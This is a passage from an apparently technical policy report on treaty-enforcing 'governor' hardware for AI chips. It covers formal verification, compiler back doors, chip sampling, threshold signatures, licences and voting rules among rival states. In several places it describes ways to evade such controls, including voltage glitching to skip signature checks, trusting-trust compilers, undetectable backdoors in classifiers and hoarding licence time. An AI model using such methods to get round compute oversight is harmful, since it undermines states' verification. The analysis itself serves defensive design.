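Rival states would still have to examine the seL4 proof's assumptions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof assumes that the hardware works and that nobody has tampered with it. It doesn't cover about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors or 1,200 lines that start the system. It also assumes that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory, which could be a problem for a governor built into a network card, because such cards can access the AI chip's memory directly. If the AI chip could also write to the governor's memory, the proof would no longer apply.

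seL4's developers report no functional correctness defects in the verified code since they completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. This is their own account, but it suggests that an attacker should target the assumptions.

Amazon took an approach with Cedar that took less work. Disselkoen and colleagues wrote a simple 1,673-line model of Cedar's main components and proved properties of the model, including that a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule. Amazon's customers use a separate program of about 15,700 lines. The team did not prove that this program matches the model, but tests whether it does every day by giving both the same random inputs.

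Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and testing found another 21. The tests missed at least nine bugs. One of these was an error in how the engine decided whether one item belonged to another, such as a user to a group. Cutler and colleagues verified the tool that translates Cedar policies into logical formulas, which makes its comparisons of old and new policies more trustworthy.

Random testing is better at finding accidental bugs than sabotage. Suppose a programmer makes the engine permit any run whose declared size is one particular 64-bit number. Testing ten million random sizes a day for ten years would have about a one in 500 million chance of including that number. Amazon's testing tool does better than chance because it favours inputs that reach untested code, and a reviewer might notice such a crude exception. But a careful saboteur would disguise the exception, so rival states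 should want a proof that covers the code on the chip as well as the model.

### A proof about three lines

A small rule shows where a proof stops. Here the sizes are in trillions of FLOP, so the limit is 10^24 FLOP:

```
size = larger of (declared, counted)
if size > 1,000,000,000,000: halt
otherwise: continue
```

A useful theorem would be that, for every pair of 64-bit values, the program halts exactly when the declared total or the count exceeds 10^12. The theorem covers about 3.4 × 10^38 combinations, so the proof would fail if the code contained a secret exception for one number or if the programmer had written "smaller" instead of "larger".

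A proof that the policy code matches its specification would still hold if the chip's count of operations were wrong, because it doesn't cover the counter. It also doesn't cover the firmware that sets how often the code runs or the circuit that is supposed to stop the chip. Nor can it establish that the negotiators agreed on 10^24 FLOP. If the specification contained an extra zero, code with the same error would still match it.

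Engineers could prove more, for example that the count never falls during a session, or that the rule runs every second as long as the clock works. Each addition would lengthen the specification, and people would have to check all of it against the treaty.

### From source code to binary

A compiler can add hidden behavior to a binary even when the source code contains none. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler with two secret changes. The first inserts a back door when the compiler compiles the program that checks passwords. The second inserts both changes when the compiler compiles a new version of itself.

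The attacker can then remove the changes from the compiler's source code, because every new compiler built with the altered one will still contain them. Someone could read all the source code of both programs and find nothing wrong. Such a compiler could recognise a governor's threshold rule and leave out the halt instruction for chips with certain serial numbers.

David A. Wheeler developed a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler from an independent source. Suppose China suspects an American compiler whose makers published its source code and used the compiler to compile itself. Chinese engineers could test it in three steps:

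1. They compile the American source code with a Chinese compiler. This produces a new version of the American compiler, with different machine instructions but the same intended behaviour.
2. They use the new version to compile the American source code again.
3. They compare the result with the original American binary.

If nobody has tampered with the American binary, the two files should match exactly, because compilers that behave identically produce the same output from the same source code. A mismatch means that somebody altered the binary or that the build process varies for some innocent reason.

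In a 2009 dissertation, Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions. He also tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one with a planted flaw. The Chinese compiler can have bugs, as long as they don't affect this compilation, but it must not contain the same trick as the American one. Rivals can meet that condition more easily than allies who share their tools. The seL4 team takes another approach for some processors, using an automatic tool to check the binary against the C code.

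An exact comparison requires a reproducible build, in which the same source code and tools always produce the same binary. Ordinary builds often vary because the tools record the time or a folder's name, or process files in a different order. Once engineers remove these differences, American and Chinese laboratories can build an update separately and compare a short fingerprint of each result. Each state would then sign only a binary that its own laboratory had reproduced. The governor's attestation could include the fingerprint of the binary it was running, but the states could trust that record only if they trusted the processor that produced it.

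### Open designs and finished chips

Petrie and Aarne expect a governor to be much easier to audit than an AI chip. It would be smaller and simpler, would not need to be as fast, and would contain fewer trade secrets, so its makers could publish the design.

Aarne and Petrie name two open hardware projects that could provide a starting point. OpenTitan is a design for a small security chip, and Caliptra is a security block that manufacturers can build into larger chips. Such projects usually have small budgets, which governments could easily increase.

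People can still hide a weakness in a published design. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a published standard for generating random numbers. They suggest an international review in which the designers justify every choice, or a new design that the rival states develop together. A joint design may be needed most for the tamper-resistant enclosure, because engineers cannot verify physical defences as thoroughly as code.

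The factory could also make something different from the published design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors randomly select one finished device in 1,000 for extensive tests, including detailed images of the circuits. If a saboteur has altered 1,000 chips, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The chance depends heavily on the number of altered chips:

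| Altered chips | Chance of sampling at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Sampling works best against schemes that alter many chips, but someone could eventually break the model draft's training ban with 100 altered H100s, and might need only one to steal a powerful AI model. To have a 95% chance of sampling at least one of 100 altered chips, inspectors would have to test about 3% of production.

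These figures assume that inspectors recognise any altered chip they test. To save money, Aarne and Petrie propose taking detailed images of only some of the sampled chips. If inspectors imaged one in ten, and only an image could reveal the alteration, their chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips would fall from 63% to about 10%. Distributing finished chips to buyers at random could make sabotage less useful, because a saboteur could not predict who would receive the altered ones.

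Another option is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne think its regular structure might make physical alterations easier to find. Engineers could also arrange the same logic in different ways, which would make it harder for a factory to know where to put a hidden circuit. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes a prototype warhead detector built on the Red Pitaya, a small computer that includes an FPGA. Inspectors can buy a commercial product like this anonymously, so the manufacturer doesn't know which units will become treaty equipment.

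### Processors from rival blocs

If states can't agree on a single trusted processor, each bloc could make its own. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two governors that follow the same specification. The device locks if their outputs differ. A back door in the American processor would then be useless unless the Chinese processor had the same one. Other countries could trust the pair as long as they didn't think the blocs were colluding.

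Requiring both blocs' processors to agree prevents one bloc from secretly permitting a banned run, but it also lets either bloc stop a legal run by making its own processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne suggest that three processors could vote instead.

| Arrangement | Can one corrupt processor permit a banned run? | Can one corrupt processor stop a legal run? |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | Yes | Yes |
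| Two that must agree | No | Yes |
| Three that vote by majority | No | No |

The third processor would have to come from a country that each bloc trusted not to side with the other. In either arrangement, a tamper-resistant enclosure has to protect the circuit that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They estimate that duplication might raise the overhead from 5% of the chip's cost to 10%. Duplicate processors don't protect against a mistake in the specification, because both would implement the same mistake.

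### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

China and the United States have already had a dispute over hidden functions in an AI chip, Nvidia's H20. Nvidia designed the chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration allowed sales to resume, China's cyberspace regulator summoned the company.

CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports that China's cyberspace regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia could track its chips and disable them remotely. The regulator also mentioned calls in the US Congress for tracking on exported chips. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and "proof materials", according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace body summons Nvidia for H20 chip security risks* (2025).

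Nvidia denied the accusation in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that built-in controls would help hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read messages and was found by researchers to have serious flaws. Nvidia's post gave no technical evidence that the H20 lacked a back door, and the regulator had given none that it had one. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work (Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025)).

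An audit might not have changed China's decision, since China may have had other motives, such as promoting its own chips. But Nvidia had no independent way to prove its case. Petrie and Aarne report that some of the security logic on Nvidia's chips appears to be formally verified. A foreign regulator can't check this because most of the design is secret.

Later events probably gave China more reason for suspicion, though they are not evidence that the H20 contained a hidden switch. In November 2026 Bill Foster, one of the American congressmen behind the tracking bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately called the bill's requirements feasible. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that Foster had nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. By the end of the month, Nvidia was expanding its chip tracking and its restrictions on foreign sales,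 according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* (2026).

A treaty governor would openly have some of the powers that China suspected Nvidia of hiding. China would have little reason to accept such a device unless its own engineers could inspect it, and the United States would want the same access to governors made in China.

### What AI changes

AI could make formal verification fast enough for regular updates. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 7-billion-parameter language model to write proofs for seL4. The model proved 52% of 660 theorems, and Isabelle checked every proof. The best previous result was 27%, on a different set of 340 theorems.

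The task was easier than verifying new software because the model received relevant definitions and intermediate results that the seL4 team had already worked out. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes two general-purpose reasoning models that could not prove an seL4 theorem, even with help and several attempts to correct their errors. This result covers only one theorem. Both papers date from early 2026, so the best models now available probably do better.

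Among newer methods, *PROMISE* (2026) builds a proof step by step with the proof checker Isabelle, while *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) starts earlier in development, writing a program and its proof together. The second approach would suit governor firmware because engineers would have to write most of it from scratch.

An AI-written proof requires no more trust than a human-written one. If an American model produced 50,000 lines of proof overnight, Chinese engineers could run them through their own checker without reading them. They would still have to read the specification, and faster updates would leave them less time to read it.

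AI models now also find flaws in mature software that people have reviewed for years. Auditors could use them to search an update for flaws before signing it, but attackers could run the same search. The state with the better model might find a flaw its rival had missed and keep it secret. This would be most dangerous under a treaty that relied on enforcement.

Formal verification reduces the advantage of having a better model. If a proof is correct and its assumptions hold, even the most capable model cannot find an input that breaks the theorem. It would have to look for a false assumption about, for example, the start-up code or the hardware.

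### Why a learned classifier resists proof

Some policies might use a classifier, a program that learns from examples to distinguish types of workload. The automated scanner that Petrie and Aarne describe could work this way.

A proof would need an exact definition of the workloads the classifier should recognise. The three-line rule has such a definition because it depends on only two numbers. Nobody can exactly describe every pattern of power use that reinforcement learning might produce, which is the reason for training a classifier.

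Engineers could prove that the governor performs the classifier's arithmetic correctly. They could sometimes also prove that small changes to a particular recording of power use would not alter the classifier's result. Neither proof would show that the classifier can recognise a disguised training run unlike any of the examples it learned from.

Auditors would learn little from reading the classifier, since it may consist of millions of learned numbers. Its developer could also plant a back door that lets a secret trigger change the classifier's output. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can hide a back door that no feasible amount of testing would reveal.

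Each bloc could train its own classifier, and the governor could flag a workload if either one raised an alarm. A trigger planted in one classifier would probably not work on the other. This would also produce more false alarms. If each classifier wrongly flagged 1% of legal workloads and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag about 2%. With that many errors, a flag should lead to an inspection, and only rules with exact definitions should halt a chip automatically.

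## How does a chip know that a policy update is authorised?

Suppose that American and Chinese auditors have both accepted version 42 of the policy. A governor in a data centre cannot detect this. It receives a file, which might come from the treaty's approvers or from an owner who wants a looser limit, and must determine whether to install the file.

### From a signed file to a running policy

The process resembles a phone's software update, except that several governments have to sign:

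1. Each approver, a state or bloc whose signature counts, computes a fingerprint (or hash) of the new policy. Petrie and Aarne use SHA-256, a standard function that turns a file of any length into 256 bits.
2. Approvers that accept the update sign the fingerprint with their secret keys.
3. The chip's owner loads the policy and the signatures onto the governor, which computes the fingerprint again for itself.
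4. The governor checks the signatures against the public keys in its memory.
5. It checks that the version number is higher than that of the policy it already has.
6. It installs the policy, restarts and records the new version number.

An attacker with physical access could try to make the governor skip step 4. Petrie and Aarne describe a common method, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's supply voltage exactly when the chip checks the signature. On an unprotected chip, this can make a bad signature pass. The governor therefore needs protection against voltage disturbances as well as good cryptography.

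### Counting the approvers

Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for k-of-n approval, which requires signatures from at least k of n named approvers. The governor stores a table of approvers and their public keys. It goes through the signatures one at a time and skips any from a name that is not in the table or that it has already counted. It checks each remaining signature against that approver's key and counts the valid ones. It accepts the update if the count reaches k and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

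Skipping repeated names stops one state from submitting its own signature k times. But the pseudocode compares names, not keys, so a state that registered one key under two names would count twice. Auditors would have to check the table for duplicate keys. The pseudocode also doesn't check the version, so an old update with enough signatures would pass. The governor therefore has to do step 5 separately.

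Some changes could need fewer signatures than others. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for changes to a parameter file within a set range. With five approvers, new code might need four signatures, while any three approvers could move the training limit between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The range needs a lower bound, or three approvers could set the limit to zero and stop all training. Changing the range must also require four signatures, because otherwise three approvers could widen it and then set a limit outside the original range.

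An update can also change the table of approvers or the value of k. This is the most dangerous kind of update because four approvers could use it to remove the fifth and then lower the quorum for all other updates. The approval rule can be more complicated than a count. For example, it could require both the American and Chinese signatures, however many others sign.

### One signature from several key shares

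With a threshold signature, the governor stores one public key, and each approver holds a share of the matching secret key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies FROST, a well-known design.

For example, a secret key can be split among three approvers so that any two can sign. If the key is 5, it can be stored as the height of the line y = 5 + 3x at x = 0. The United States receives the height at x = 1, which is 8, China receives the height at x = 2, which is 11, and a third approver receives the height at x = 3, which is 14. Any two of these points determine the line, and so the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. Real keys can have 76 digits, and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number.

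Whoever draws the line knows the key. Connolly and colleagues describe how a trusted dealer could draw it, but rival states would have no such dealer. They would need distributed key generation, in which each approver draws its own secret line and privately sends each of the others a point on it. Say the United States draws 1 + x, China 3 + x and the third approver 1 + x. China's share is the sum of the three heights at x = 2, which is 3 + 5 + 3 = 11, as before. The three lines add up to 5 + 3x, though nobody has seen that line. In practice, the approvers also publish values that let the others detect a false point.

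Signing takes two rounds. A coordinator passes messages between the signers and needs no secrets. In the first round, each signer picks secret one-time numbers and sends the coordinator commitments, which fix the numbers without revealing them. In the second round, the coordinator sends every signer the message to be signed and all the commitments. Each signer uses these to calculate the same number, called the challenge, and then returns a signature share. The coordinator adds the shares together.

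Suppose the United States and China sign, the challenge is 4, and their one-time numbers are 7 and 9. Each key share gets a weight that depends on who is signing. Here the weights are 2 and −1, so the weighted shares add up to the key, 2 × 8 − 11 = 5.

| Signer | One-time number + weight × key share × challenge | Signature share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 + 2 × 8 × 4 | 71 |
| China | 9 − 1 × 11 × 4 | −35 |
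| Total | | 36 |

Someone who held the whole key and used 16 as the one-time number would also get 16 + 5 × 4 = 36. The governor therefore receives an ordinary signature, which it can check with ordinary software even though no computer ever held the whole key. To block a forgery attack on earlier designs, the real protocol gives each signer two one-time numbers and combines them using a factor calculated from the message and all the commitments.

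The one-time numbers must never repeat. If the United States used 7 again with a challenge of 6, its signature share would be 103. Anyone who had seen both signature shares could subtract 71 from 103, divide by 4 and recover the American key share, 8.

FROST cannot produce a signature if a chosen signer refuses to take part or sends a bad signature share. The coordinator can identify who sent a bad share and start again with the third approver. The coordinator also chooses the message, so each signer has to check the fingerprint before signing.

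### A list or a shared key

A list of separate signatures shows who approved an update, but a FROST signature looks the same whichever two approvers produced it. This suits a bank better than a treaty, because governments will want to know who voted to tighten their limits. *Introducing Pebble* (Lapiha, 2026) describes an extension that ties the signers' identities to a standard signature, but it is the developer's own account of a new product. Even with a list, Petrie and Aarne point out, a state can easily prove that another signed an update, but proving that the other did not sign would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its key.

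Replacing an approver is also simpler with a list. The remaining approvers sign a new table, and each chip that installs it stops counting the old key. With a shared key, they can issue new shares of the same key, but the old shares still work together. In the example, a departed approver and one accomplice who had kept an old share could keep signing valid updates. Nobody can prove that an old share no longer exists, so it is safer to generate a new key and install its public half on every chip, which removes much of the convenience of having one key.

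A thief who steals one key or one share gains one vote. Loss is harder to recover from when every approver must sign. If the United States and China are the only approvers and both must sign, the policy could never be updated again if either state's key were destroyed and that state had no backup.

The usual argument for using a single signature is that it takes up less space. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains*, for example, treats signature size as the main drawback of ML-DSA, the leading new American signature standard.

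That 2026 paper gives the size of an ML-DSA signature as 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, depending on the security level. Signatures this large are a burden for a system that stores millions of transactions, but they are trivial for a governor that installs a few updates a year, since five of the largest total about 23 kilobytes.

States could use a list between countries and shared keys within each country. The American key might be split among three agencies, any two of which could sign. One corrupt official then couldn't forge the American signature, and a fire in one building wouldn't leave the United States unable to sign. The governor would still receive one American signature and one Chinese one.

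### Working precedents

The Update Framework, an open specification for distributing software securely, already uses many of these ideas. A root file lists the public keys for each task and how many of them must sign. To replace it, the maintainers need signatures from a quorum of the old keys and a quorum of the new ones. The signatures from the new keys also prove that their holders have working keys. A device that has missed several changes goes through the root files in order. A chip that had spent two years in a warehouse could update its list of approvers in the same way, although a thief with a quorum of old keys could make it accept false root files.

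The internet's naming system relies on a root key to authenticate all the others. About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet at one of two guarded sites in the United States to use it. At least three of a site's seven credential holders must help unlock the device that contains the key, and the organisers stream the event and publish the records.

These ceremonies have run for more than a decade, with some disruptions. The organisers postponed the first replacement of the root key by a year, to October 2018, after finding signs that some networks were not ready for the new key. In February 2020 a faulty safe delayed a ceremony by several days. That April, because of the pandemic, the organisers signed nine months of material in one session instead of the usual three months. Treaty approvers would need a timetable that allows for similar disruptions.

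The ceremonies are a weaker model for trust between rivals, because each device holds the whole key and both sites are in one country. China would have good reason to insist on a separate key that never left its own territory.

### When a signature algorithm fails

All of this assumes that nobody can forge a signature. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses allow forged signatures. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to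 those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than previously planned.

The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. That order is a problem for a treaty between rivals, because a state that secretly knew how to forge signatures could supply the other approvers' votes itself and defeat k-of-n approval without opening a chip.

Petrie and Aarne recommended quantum-resistant signatures for governors in April 2025, but newer algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though it affected no production system. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness now depends on being able to change algorithms rather than on trusting any one of them.

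A governor can change signature algorithms through an ordinary update that contains new checking code and new public keys. The approvers sign this update with the old algorithm, so they have to issue it before anyone breaks that algorithm, because an attacker who had broken it could forge a migration update.

The code that runs first when a chip powers on is harder to change, because manufacturers usually build it permanently into the silicon. If that code recognises only one algorithm, no update can replace that algorithm. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar warning from the US National Security Agency about equipment in general, that some of what organisations buy today may be impossible to secure later. AI chips with governors would take years to replace, so the first design should settle which algorithms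 this code recognises.

A sensible precaution would be to build in two algorithms from different mathematical families and require each approver to sign with both, so that an attacker would have to break both. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST's SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which the governor already needs for fingerprints. Its signatures can reach about 50 kilobytes, which a governor can easily handle a few times a year.

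### Splitting a post-quantum key

A large quantum computer would break FROST, and finding a replacement is difficult. *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures* (De Sclavis, Nardelli and Pedicini, 2026) points out that NIST's post-quantum standards cover only ordinary signatures. The existing threshold versions of post-quantum signatures are often less practical.

The obstacle to group signing in ML-DSA is a step called rejection sampling. A signer produces a candidate signature, discards it if its numbers fall outside certain bounds, and tries again, because a discarded candidate could leak information about the key. A group of signers must therefore decide together whether to discard a candidate without any of them seeing it. They can avoid this problem by masking the secret with extra random noise, but according to *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), that increases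 the signature to about 17 kilobytes and an ordinary ML-DSA checker no longer accepts it.

In *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, Celi, del Pino and colleagues present what they call the first practical threshold scheme whose signatures pass the standard ML-DSA check. Each signer tests its own part before revealing it, and the group then checks that the combined signature fits the standard format. The scheme works for up to six parties, includes distributed key generation, and stays secure even if most of the parties are dishonest. At ML-DSA's lowest security level, each party sends between 21 kilobytes and about 1 megabyte per signature, and one signing attempt between parties on different continents takes less than a second.

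*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) allows any number of parties and needs only two rounds once some preparation is complete. Each signature leaks a little about the key, and an attacker could recover the key after about a billion signatures, so *TALUS* requires a new key after about 16,000. Four updates a year would take some 4,000 years to reach that limit, but signing a separate permit for each of a million chips would exceed it at once.

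The fully distributed version of TALUS assumes an honest majority, which is a more serious limitation for a treaty. A quorum of T needs at least 2T − 1 parties (Kao and Chang), so five approvers could require three signatures but not four, and two approvers could not require both. Another version avoids this by relying on a trusted processor, which again raises the question of who made the processor. The scheme by Celi and colleagues fits a small group of rival states better.

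Neither FROST nor threshold ML-DSA is an official standard. NIST has collected 60 preliminary proposals for threshold cryptography, including FROST and at least three threshold versions of ML-DSA, but by November 2026 it had not set deadlines for full submissions. According to *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandao and Peralta, 2026), the full submissions will lead to public analysis and then a report, which may recommend further steps. A treaty that started soon would do better to use a list of separate post-quantum signatures, which needs no new cryptography.

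### Making owners install the update

Under an agreement that relies on verification, approvers can publish each update. A chip's attestation shows which policy it is running, so other states can see who has not installed the new one. Enforcement requires a stronger mechanism than publication, because an owner who dislikes a lower limit could keep the old policy.

Petrie and Aarne propose an operating licence, a signed message with an expiry date and a minimum policy version. The governor stops the chip if the licence expires or if the chip's policy is older than the minimum. Suppose version 42 lowers the training limit. The next licence names 42 as the minimum, and a chip still on version 41 stops when it loads that licence or when its old one expires. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore the new limit for up to three months.

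Shorter licences close that gap but give operators more work, especially where they keep chips off the internet for security. A licence can arrive by any channel, including a memory stick. Petrie and Aarne also suggest a data diode, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. It could deliver a fresh licence every day without creating a route for stealing a model.

The governor needs to measure the licence period. A secure clock keeps running while the chip is off. A cycle counter is simpler but measures only how long the chip has worked, so an owner can save unused time for later. An owner could store 1,000 H100s with 90 unused days each, then use them two years later to perform nearly 4 × 10^24 FLOP under the old policy, about four times the model draft's ban threshold. Petrie and Aarne suggest that usage reports could reduce this risk. If the governor uses a clock, it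 can check the clock against the date on each new licence and prevent it from falling behind that date.

Licences also create a new way to attack a rival. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed the governors for another bloc's chips, it could plant a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict those chips. A single licence for all chips would be harder to turn against one country than a separate licence for each chip.

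Rollback protection stops owners from reinstalling an older policy. An old policy's signatures remain valid even after engineers discover a flaw in it, so the governor keeps a minimum version number in memory that can only count upwards. If version 42 turns out to be faulty, the approvers can reissue the code of version 41 as version 43. The governor should raise the minimum only after the new policy has started successfully, because otherwise a failed installation could leave the chip with no policy it is allowed to run.

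Some devices store this number by blowing tiny fuses, which nobody can restore. A bank of 64 fuses would last 16 years at four updates a year, but just over a year at one a week. If parameter files change often, their version numbers should be kept in rewritable protected memory.

### Two valid updates with the same number

Version numbers do not help if approvers sign two different updates, both numbered 42. Each would pass every check described so far. Suppose three of five approvers can change the training limit. The United States and one ally sign a limit of 10^24 FLOP, China and one ally sign a limit of 10^23, and the fifth approver signs both. Each limit would then have three valid signatures, so American chips could run under one and Chinese chips under the other.

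The size of the quorum determines how many approvers must collude to authorise both updates. If each update needs k signatures from n approvers, at least 2k − n approvers must sign both. That means one approver under a 3-of-5 rule and three under a 4-of-5 rule. Under a 2-of-4 rule, nobody has to sign both, because two separate pairs could each approve an update. A smaller quorum for parameter changes is convenient, but it makes it easier to double-sign changes to the most important numbers.

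With separate signatures, an approver who signs two different files with the same version number can be identified, because the two signatures are themselves proof. A FROST signature would hide who had signed twice. An approver might also sign twice innocently, by signing a draft and then a corrected version, so every new draft should get a new version number.

Someone still has to notice that two versions exist. Governors could compare policy fingerprints before their chips exchange data, but American and Chinese chips may never connect to one another. A public append-only log would cover that case. Anyone can read the log, and a short summary is computed from all its entries, so the operator cannot delete or alter an old entry without changing the summary. Web browsers already use such logs to expose falsely issued website certificates.

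The governor could reject any update without proof that the log contained it. In a log of 1,000 updates, the proof takes about ten fingerprints, or 320 bytes, and can accompany the update to a chip with no internet connection. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different countries. To prevent this, each bloc could run a log that accepted only one update per version number, and governors could require proof from both logs. Either bloc could then block an update by refusing to log it, so this protection suits an agreement that already gives both a veto.

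The logs would also help against forged signatures. If one state secretly learned to forge the other's signature, the governors would still reject the forged update until it appeared in both logs, where the other state's engineers would find an approval they had never given.

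## What happens when the signatories cannot agree on an update?

Suppose version 42 of the policy expires in two weeks and the approvers still disagree about version 43. The chips' behavior on the expiry date depends on voting rules that the approvers need to have settled long before.

Aarne and Petrie propose a basic set of rules, which they consider simple and probably workable:

- Every approver must sign a change to the policy.
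- Each policy contains its own expiry date, for example three months after release. A chip without a valid policy locks.
- A majority of approvers can extend the current policy without changing it.

They assume only a few approvers, all major states or blocs. Smaller states could share one vote as a bloc, which would give them a reason to join.

### Three blocs and one limit

Take three approvers: an American-led bloc, a Chinese-led bloc and a bloc of other states.

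| Blocs acting together | Change the policy | Extend it | Block a change | Let it lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | No | Yes | No |
| Two | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the training limit is 10^24 FLOP. Algorithms have improved, so the Chinese bloc and the bloc of other states want to cut the limit to 3 × 10^23. The American bloc refuses, so the limit stays at 10^24. Before the policy expires, any two blocs can extend it for another three months.

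But the two blocs that want the cut could refuse to extend the policy until the American bloc accepts it. The American bloc cannot extend the policy alone, so every governed chip would lock, including those of the two blocs making the threat. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that with three approvers, any two can make demands of the third in this way.

With only two approvers, such as the United States and China, a majority means both, so under the basic rules either could stop all the chips by declining to sign. If one signature were enough for an extension, neither could stop the chips alone, but either could keep an outdated policy in force indefinitely. Adding a third approver avoids both problems, provided that each rival trusts it not to side with the other.

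### What each rule costs

Unanimity protects states from rules that serve others' political aims, but it limits a new restriction to what the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. If the strictest limits the three blocs would accept are 10^23, 3 × 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, they can agree to lower the limit to 10^24 but no further. Adding approvers makes abuse harder, but it also slows negotiations and makes it more likely that one of them is very tolerant of risk.

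Unanimity also makes a limit hard to raise, since the most cautious approver can block any increase. But a fixed limit becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, so deadlock favours whoever wants a looser one. The approvers could reverse this by writing a schedule of reductions into the policy from the start, so that the limit keeps falling unless they all agree to stop it.

The main alternative is a supermajority, in which a change needs k of n votes and powerful states may hold several votes each. If a change needs seven of ten votes, a state with three votes cannot block it when the other seven are in favor. The state needs four votes for a veto, or n − k + 1 in general. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few.) Without a veto, a state risks the others combining against it. They could slow down a type of chip used mainly by that state's companies, or refuse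 to relax a rule until the state shared its technology.

Some states might welcome a way to restrain a state that was becoming too powerful, especially if nobody yet knew which state that would be. Major states would probably still insist on vetoes, which would bring back most of the problems of unanimity. As a compromise for the treaty itself, Finke suggests naming a subset of signatories whose agreement is enough to move to the next phase.

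Expiry dates force owners to update. If governments relied on attestation and punishment instead, a state could wait to install an update until its rivals had installed it, and for a while only that state could break the new rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest policy lifetimes of perhaps one month at first, while engineers are still finding bugs, and longer ones once the firmware is stable.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) considers licences that last for days, which gives operators time to restore a broken network connection. Governments would need longer than that to settle a dispute over limits. If an attacker destroyed all the signing keys, no one could update the limits or renew the licences, and the chips would permanently stop working once their licences expired.

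An expiring policy gives negotiators a harsher deadline than an expiring treaty does. The United States and Russia extended New START, their last treaty limiting strategic nuclear weapons, shortly before it was due to expire. It has since lapsed, but both countries still have working missiles. Under the basic rules for chips, every party's data centres would stop if the parties missed the deadline, including those of parties that had wanted to renew.

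Extensions reduce that threat, but a low quorum lets a bloc evade agreed limits. Suppose one signature is enough to extend a policy. All three blocs sign a stricter version 43, and one of them then secretly extends version 42 for chips in a hidden data centre. Those chips have a valid signature and cannot detect that a newer policy exists. Requiring two signatures means that the cheating bloc needs another bloc's help, but it also lets two blocs refuse an extension to force concessions from the third.

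Attestation would expose the old version on any chip inspectors could reach, but the owner could claim that missing chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's key inside a governor that cannot sign conflicting versions, though they leave its design to further research.

There is also a case for accepting the veto. If frontier AI could endanger everyone, perhaps its development should stop whenever a major state objects. The veto would be easier to accept if it covered only chips used for research and development, so that hospitals and businesses could keep running finished models on other chips. The approvers would then need a reliable way to keep research and development off those other chips.

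### A floor that nobody can remove

A baseline policy could provide that separation if chips fell back to it instead of locking. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it permit computation on small clusters with slow outside connections, as well as specific workloads that authorities have permanently approved. A hospital could then keep using an approved model, and a university could keep running an approved simulation.

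If the baseline is generous enough, the approvers might not need extensions. States might also accept a supermajority rule more readily, since the worst the others could do is push their chips back to the baseline. A state that mostly used finished models would lose little from this, but one trying to train frontier models would lose a great deal. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

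A baseline works as a guarantee only if later updates cannot take it away, but this also lets an owner who benefits from a bug in the baseline refuse the repair. Petrie and Aarne point out that the baseline's level is also hard to choose. A high baseline leaves little for the treaty to control, and a low one is almost the same as locking the chip.

Better algorithms make the choice harder, because a cluster that was harmless when it was permitted could later become able to train a dangerous model and would still be permitted. People may also discover how to misuse an approved model long after its approval became permanent. A ten-year baseline would limit both problems, but states would then have a guarantee for only ten years.

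### Rules that bind later rules

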